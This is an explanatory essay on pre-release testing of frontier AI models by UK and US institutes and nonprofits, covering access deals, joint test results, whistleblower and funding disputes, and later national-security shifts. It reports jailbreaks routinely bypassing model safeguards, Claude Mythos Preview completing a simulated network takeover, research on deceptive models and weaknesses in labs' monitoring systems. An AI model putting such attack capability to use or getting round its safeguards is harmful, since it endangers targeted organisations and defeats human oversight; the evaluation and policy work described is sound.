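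In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to a plan for agencies in ten countries and the European Union to test new models before and after release, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Sunak welcomed the companies' decision to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The practical terms did not become public.

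### Two institutes without legal powers

Around the summit, both governments set up permanent bodies to do the testing. Sunak turned his task force into the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), with £100 million of public money and staff hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) followed from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. It became part of NIST, which specialises in measurement and standards, and had roughly a tenth of the British budget. Both institutes have since changed their names.

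Neither institute could legally require a developer to do anything, including hand over a model or document, allow an extra week, delay a release or fix a fault. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report the results of their own safety tests, but it gave US AISI no right to run tests itself. UK AISI still had no basis in statute a year after its launch, according to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). In October 2025 a British minister still described its work as voluntary collaboration, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

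The institutes could ask for a good deal, however, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a fairly complete list of what an evaluator needs:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model as well as the version for the public
- the ability to switch other safeguards on and off
- permission to fine-tune the model
- regular conversations with the company's own testers, and their results
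- a guarantee that the company will not log the tests
- enough time to finish, check the results and report back before release

ARC had lacked the third of these with GPT-4, and it also hadn't had enough time with the right version. A government-backed institute was in a better position to ask for these things, but a company could still refuse.

In Britain, the voluntary promises also reduced the pressure for a law. When MPs asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether she would introduce an AI bill in that session, she said no and pointed to the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript. *Safety first?*, a paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, describes the same choice of institutes over binding rules in several countries. Defenders of this approach could fairly argue that a government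 needs to understand a technology before it can regulate it well. But relying on a voluntary agreement instead of a law works only if companies keep to it, and in 2024 people began to doubt that they were doing so.

### The access complaints of 2024

The first complaints came from the companies, which in February 2024 wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if UK AISI found a fault, according to Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, which relayed Financial Times reporting. They also wanted the government to move faster. The government replied that it would share findings as appropriate and that, where it found risks, it would expect the companies "to take any relevant action ahead of launching", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. It had no legal power to require them to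 do so. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

That spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with UK AISI before release, and only Google DeepMind had done so. The AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised the story, called Claude 3 the most powerful model available to the public and added that Anthropic had released it without giving the institute any time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

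In May the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models. If true, it said, this would undermine the institute's mission, and it asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, as Computer Weekly reported. Half a year after the summit, the MPs who scrutinise the technology department did not know whether the companies were keeping their promise. The institute's secrecy kept the companies' plans confidential, but it also concealed any failure to cooperate.

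The evidence since then is partial. UK AISI announced in early 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. Three people later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. Both facts fit Politico's account, in which Google DeepMind was the exception. By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, but TIME could identify only three frontier models tested before launch, though the true number may be higher.

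Clark had a point about the difficulty. UK AISI planned its tests in three tiers, with a worrying result at one tier triggering the next. The first tier is mostly automatic and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The second takes another one to two weeks, and the third, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several more. A model that raised concerns at every tier might therefore need five weeks or longer. To save time, UK AISI designed its tests and drafted its reports before it got access, and it considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model. Still, Google DeepMind had provided access, and by that October Anthropic had too, which suggests that the obstacles were mainly planning and priorities.

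### The US agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also do joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. US AISI, working closely with UK AISI, planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

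Access after release was useful because users keep discovering new ways to get more out of a model, and a government that can test only once will miss them. But the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The government also announced them without publishing the text, so outsiders could not find out how many days of access the institute would get, whether it could use a version without safeguards, who would decide what to publish, or what would happen if the institute thought a model's release should be delayed.

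Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) pointed out that the agreements came as California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development. A company facing such a bill has a reason to show that voluntary testing works, but that doesn't make the agreements a tactic. Both companies had promised outside testing a year earlier, before the bill existed. The US institute had a smaller budget than the British one, but it had one potential advantage. Most leading developers are American, so Congress could require access by law if they withdrew it, whereas Britain has little jurisdiction over them.

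### A joint test: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint test results, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released on 22 October. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the institutes had a "limited period of access" before the release, but the report does not give its length.

Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried the model on a set of practice tasks and read through the results for problems that might be holding it back, such as an unclear prompt or a broken tool. They fixed these, ran the full set, reviewed the results and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. They covered four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For comparison, they also tested an older Claude and two OpenAI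 models. The main scores appear in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
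| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the first row, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best rival solved 14. The institutes measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes out of 40, this gives √(0.325 × 0.675) ÷ √40, or about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two models. Staff had also tuned their test software to Claude, partly to avoid missing a dangerous lead, so some of Claude's better scores may reflect the tuning.

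In biology, US AISI gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, the model did much worse than human experts in nearly every category. With software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did better than the experts on questions about those sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings. Such secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone who wants to misuse them. But it meant that the public learned least about one of the risks that most justified having a state institute.

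The safeguards did badly in both institutes' tests. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and "routinely" got round the safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Developers can also protect against misuse in other ways, such as by monitoring accounts. Anthropic released the model despite these results. The institutes did not say in their reports whether Anthropic changed anything in response, and TIME found that UK AISI generally did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

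The institutes published their results four weeks after the model went on sale. Other researchers could still use them, but it was too late to inform a public debate about whether to release the model. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. The warning was fair, because they had tested a few abilities for a short time and had spent far less on the model's attempts than human experts would have cost. The publication still improved on the GPT-4 test, because ARC's findings had first appeared in OpenAI's own report, whereas the institutes published theirs in their own names and included a result unfavourable to the developer.

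In December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. The test covered the same domains as the first except safeguards, and the institutes received a version without all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. That version also had trouble using software tools, so staff adapted their tests to help it recover from errors. With ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, whose help few nonprofits could have arranged, read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths would mean in real operations.

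### Who did what by the end of 2024

A rough division of labour had emerged by then. The state institutes concentrated on risks to national security. In October 2024 a White House memorandum told US AISI to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. UK AISI chose areas where it thought government expertise would add something without duplicating the work of others, especially chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

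Nonprofits studied dangers that come from the model itself. METR continued to study whether models could act on their own over long tasks, while Apollo Research looked for deception and tested o1 before its release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists METR alongside both state institutes as a tester of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The division of work between nonprofits and state institutes was loose, since UK AISI also tested how well models could act autonomously. METR depended on donations for its funding, but it needed the developers to give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

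Developers still decided whether to release their models. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes them as "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told TIME that a public-interest body should make the pivotal decisions about the technology, and that only governments could do so legitimately. Her institute could report a danger to a company and to ministers, but no law let ministers stop a launch. Irving said the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by January 2025 it had not put any before Parliament.

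## 2024 and after: contracts, terms of service and money as limits on speech

By the end of 2024, state institutes and nonprofits were testing some models before release, but people who had learned something worrying about a developer were not always free to say it. The limits came mostly from private arrangements with developers rather than from governments. These arrangements look routine: the papers an employee signs on leaving, the terms a user accepts on opening an account, and the funding for outside research. Each led to a public dispute between early 2024 and early 2025.

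### OpenAI's exit contracts

Technology companies commonly ask staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based only on public information. An employer normally offers something in return for that promise, such as a severance payment, but OpenAI instead put at risk something its employees had already earned.

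OpenAI employees received part of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value that "vests", or becomes their own, after a set time in the job. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. Even admitting that the agreement existed broke it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no worries or because they had signed. A separation letter that Vox obtained, and that Hasnain quotes on a personal website, gave departing staff 60 days to decide.

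Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Business Insider reported that Vox then published incorporation papers, signed by Altman in April 2023, for the holding company that handled the equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day limit. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The signatures don't prove that Altman or Kwon read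 every clause, but they make it hard to blame the terms on junior staff.

The threat could silence employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, so the fact that it never did is a weaker defence than it sounds. An employee who sees a 10% chance of losing $2 million by speaking faces an expected loss of $200,000, which would keep many people quiet.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", CNBC reported. A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees, so some still could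 not speak freely. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also remained in place.

### The staff letter and the whistleblower laws

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that developers know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to disclose, so staff are among the few people who can hold developers to account until governments oversee them properly. But confidentiality agreements, they said, let staff raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring the problem.

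The signatories asked developers to give up agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to stop using vested pay to punish such criticism. They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and to be free to criticise in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Their last and most contentious request was that companies not punish staff for publishing confidential information about risks if other routes had failed or no adequate anonymous route existed.

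A developer could reasonably object that this lets each employee decide when to disclose its secrets, including ones that attackers want. The letter partly addresses this, since its signatories accepted that staff should never release more than necessary and should first use the company's anonymous process if it has one. But the letter doesn't settle who decides that the process has failed.

By then OpenAI had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, The Decoder reported. Both were internal, whereas the signatories had wanted staff to be able to report concerns outside the company as well. An independent organisation receiving such reports would need some of the expertise that evaluators such as METR have. Whether staff may talk candidly to an evaluator was still in dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

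Former employees became bolder. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. One, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of company practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so readers may discount the accusation somewhat. Under the old exit terms, though, a former employee who had signed would have risked their equity by making such an accusation.

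Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the things that worry safety researchers are legal. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, also protects some warnings about dangers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared that a model would help criminals shut down one hospital's computers might get no protection. Late amendments also narrowed the group of workers who qualify, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text favours employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem in someone else's area has weaker protection.

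The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring proof that anyone broke a law. It would also bar contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

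Even under a good law, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in such a case can prove retaliation, and that coworkers deciding whether to speak up will have noticed.

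### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

Researchers without a contract or a job at a developer can still study its products as customers. They must then accept its terms of service, which typically forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, even though testing those safeguards often requires bypassing them. If the company objects, it can close a researcher's account in the middle of a study, and it could also sue. Researchers also fear prosecution under American anti-hacking law, which forbids unauthorised access to computers.

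In late 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of stills from well-known films. Midjourney suspended his account and others he opened to continue. A few months later, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times, which was suing it over copyright, had paid someone to "hack" its products. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT into reproducing its articles. OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit rather than threatening a neutral researcher, but its claim showed how a company might describe unwelcome testing.

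In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue them for this work. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose access to the model. Over 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

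Criminals might pose as researchers to claim the protection of a safe harbour. A company that sees a user repeatedly asking for instructions to make a nerve agent can't tell why, and it would be reckless to leave every such account open. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted outsiders, such as universities, decide which researchers qualify, or that they give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours only for those who follow established good practice, and want them to avoid a "liability gap", in which a careless tester causes harm and nobody has to pay for it.

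Several developers already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, and OpenAI extended its promise to some academic research on model safety. There was much less progress on the larger request, which was to protect researchers from account suspension and have someone other than the company decide who deserves that protection. Bommasani and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to California in June 2025, and Brundage and colleagues recommended them to governments and developers in January 2026. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues listed lost access and legal threats among the risks researchers face.

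Developers give some researchers free use of their models, but critics they turn away are still bound by the ordinary terms of service. The safe harbour proposal was meant for those critics.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, published FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It consisted of several hundred original problems that could take a professional mathematician hours or days. The problems had to stay secret for the benchmark to be useful, because a high score from a model trained on them would show only that the model had memorised the answers.

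On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Around the same time Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that line and complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted this was a mistake. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

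Besides providing funding, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. To check this, Epoch prepared 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from the company.

One of the critics' two complaints was that OpenAI might have gained an unfair advantage on the test. When Epoch ran its own test of the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, which seemed at first to support this complaint. But the released model differed from the December version, OpenAI had probably used far more computing power, and the two tests covered different selections of problems. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Publishing the lower score also counts slightly in Epoch's favour, because an organisation afraid of offending its funder would have been slower to do so.

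The other complaint was about the silence, and the critics were right. Some mathematicians might have refused to help a developer or asked for different terms, but the contract took away that choice. Readers who saw o3's score in December also had reason to want to know that the company reporting it had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Epoch could have met this complaint with one sentence on the day it launched the benchmark if its contract had allowed it.

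### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators of frontier models have since written down quite different rules about money. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. Apollo Research asks its clients to pay a fair market price. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives and took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

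METR has tightened its rules on donations from developers' staff. In a fundraising post that appears to date from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR would take donations from individual employees of developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. She gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". By 2026, according to METR's *Why donate?*, it could no longer accept any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. The stricter rule shrinks METR's pool of potential donors, because the staff of developers include many people who have both money and a strong interest in AI safety.

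METR seems able to afford it. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments, tests of the systems that monitor AI agents, and investigations of incidents. Barnes had explained that METR, with a few dozen staff, needs sums like this because judging a developer's safety arguments requires hiring people whom developers also want, at a time when the pay developers offer is rising steeply.

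But METR and AVERI do accept free access to models from the companies they assess, and METR describes the amount as significant. If an evaluator uses $2 million of free access that it would otherwise have bought, it has $2 million more to spend on salaries, just as if the developer had given it cash. In one respect, free access creates more dependence than cash, because an evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. When scoring independence, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, and a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

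Equity creates a less visible tie. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two funders who invested in Anthropic, pay for a large part of AI safety work, and METR's supporters include Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even an investor who plans to give away all the proceeds has a conflict of interest. If Anthropic's value rises, the investor has more to give to safety research, and a damning report on Anthropic could reduce the funding for later reports. An evaluator's staff can work this out for themselves, so it could influence a report even if no funder asks for a change.

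Defenders of these arrangements answer that evaluators need funding from some source. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry, in which clients pay for the work. To keep payment from affecting results, Apollo refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome, takes no grants or investments outside its evaluation contracts from organisations it evaluates, and removes any employee with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. An evaluator funded by donations also faces pressure, since donors have opinions and can stop giving. METR spreads this risk over many donors, including the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office, so it has some reason to keep governments content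 too.

Some people also defend giving equity to a company's safety staff. When a researcher who holds shares argues for delaying a launch, colleagues can see that this goes against the researcher's own interest and may take the argument more seriously. The effect is weaker in public, where listeners often can't tell what would help or hurt the share price, and it hardly applies to outside evaluators.

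The best evidence that payment affects findings comes from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment in which auditors for a randomly chosen group of factories were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the rechecking.

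There is much less evidence from AI, and it is mixed. Despite its free access, METR has published weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Epoch published a score that embarrassed its funder. These cases show that ties to a developer don't always stop evaluators from publishing unwelcome findings. They don't show how often evaluators soften a sentence or choose a safer question. Measuring that would require something like the Gujarat design, with a second team that has no tie to the developer repeating some evaluations.

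Brundage and colleagues would not wait for such evidence before making auditors disclose their financial relationships and imposing a cooling-off period on people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They also want other ways of paying for audits to be tried urgently, and Brundage has since mentioned a fund that the whole industry would pay into. Disclosure is the easiest of these measures and would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath, but it leaves the financial incentive in place and relies on readers to judge how much that incentive matters.

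## February 2025 to July 2026: the state institutes turn to national security

At the start of 2025 the British and American institutes could test a model only if its developer agreed, and neither gained the power to require testing over the next eighteen months. In that period both governments removed the word "safety" from their institute's name and told it to concentrate on national security. Part of this change only relabelled existing work. The larger changes came later, mostly in Washington, and affected who could read the test results and who ran the institute.

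### New names and new duties

The first change came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory.

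Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. They were mostly right, since UK AISI had already chosen weapons and cyberattacks as main subjects in 2024, though the work on crime was new. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle warned that risks might come not only from people misusing models but "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's remit therefore still included models that deceive their users or escape their control, although its new name might seem to exclude them.

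The government announced the new name on 14 February, along with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science, and said it wanted similar deals with other leading companies. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, so UK AISI did not become a business partner of a company it tests. But UK AISI depends on ministers, and ministers who hope a developer will help with economic growth have a reason not to embarrass that developer.

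The American change came in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was more hostile to the institute's past, complaining in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept the testing, and CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

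Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group ARI, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that it replaced long-term risk reduction and public accountability with speed and global competition. Both readings have some merit, because the testing continued but the duties around it changed. CAISI's duties now included comparing American models with foreign ones, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in US adversaries' systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

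That last duty is odd for a tester because it makes CAISI an advocate abroad for the companies whose products it examines at home. Capture usually means gradual influence, but this role was assigned openly. The word "demonstrable" could also narrow CAISI's work, since much of what worries the safety community, such as a future model evading human control, is hard to demonstrate before it happens. But Lutnick's list began with "such as", so it did not forbid CAISI to study those risks.

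| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 (renamed again in autumn 2026) |
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, harm from the models themselves | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws in foreign models |
| Dropped or given less weight | Bias and freedom of speech | Risks that are not yet "demonstrable" |
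| New duties | Research on criminal misuse | Comparing US and foreign models, opposing foreign regulation |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |

Neither government mentioned its institute's budget when it announced the new name. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre gets about an eighth as much funding as its British counterpart. The gap was at least as wide before the renamings.

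### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre now had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta, which had promised outside testing in 2023.

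NIST's original notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the terms in general language. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research on them. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across the government can take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

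The agreements also support testing in classified environments, a change from a year earlier, when Lutnick had told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. On a classified system, a weapons expert could ask directly about a dangerous virus instead of using the harmless substitutes that British testers used.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. If it did nearly all of them after the first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month, a respectable rate for such a small office. But NIST's notice did not name the models or give any results. NIST also did not say how long CAISI gets with each model, who decides what to publish, or what happens if a test goes badly. The notice mentioned "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer is free to ignore a finding.

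Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. That is a fair description of the politics, but for CAISI the agreements mostly extended to three more companies the work it was already doing with two.

This short notice soon disappeared. On 11 May Reuters found that the link led to an error message and, later, to CAISI's general website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. In June, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take the notice down while the officials completed an executive order on model testing. Hindustan Times ran the Journal's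 story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The same story reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had imposed a more serious restriction by telling CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI went on testing models and advising other agencies, but the public lost access to its findings. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

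OpenAI defended CAISI, calling for it to have more money and responsibility, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the quality of the centre's testing. A company lobbying for its own overseer deserves some suspicion, because it may prefer a familiar civilian office to security officials who could delay a launch. But a developer would also defend CAISI if it thought the tests were good, so these statements don't show which motive OpenAI had, and it may well have had both.

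### Mythos Preview in London and Brussels

UK AISI, which had turned to security first, continued to publish. Its best-known test of this period was of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to 12 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that UK AISI evaluated the model before the launch. UK AISI published its findings within a week of the announcement, compared with four weeks for the first joint British and American results in 2024.

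The AI Security Institute published the findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Staff first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. Because these challenges test separate skills and a real attack needs many steps in the right order, the institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

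Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed in general. The institute expected it to do better with more computing power.

The institute cautioned that staff had given the model access to the network at the start, that the network had no defenders, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Staff concluded that once inside, the model could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own, but they could not say whether it would get through good defences. It failed a second simulation, of industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery. In May a newer version of Mythos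 became the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

European Union bodies had much more difficulty getting access to Mythos. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe soon after the announcement, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. The German agency had learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which relays this reporting, attributes the difficulty to a lack of technical capacity. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire specialists, partly because of rigid pay scales. The British institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

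Britain got the model even though the EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, which suggests that legal powers may not be what an overseer mainly needs. One reason is that the law's main obligations apply once a company puts a model on the European market, which Anthropic had not done, as Laura Caroli, who helped draft the law, pointed out. Another is that the AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

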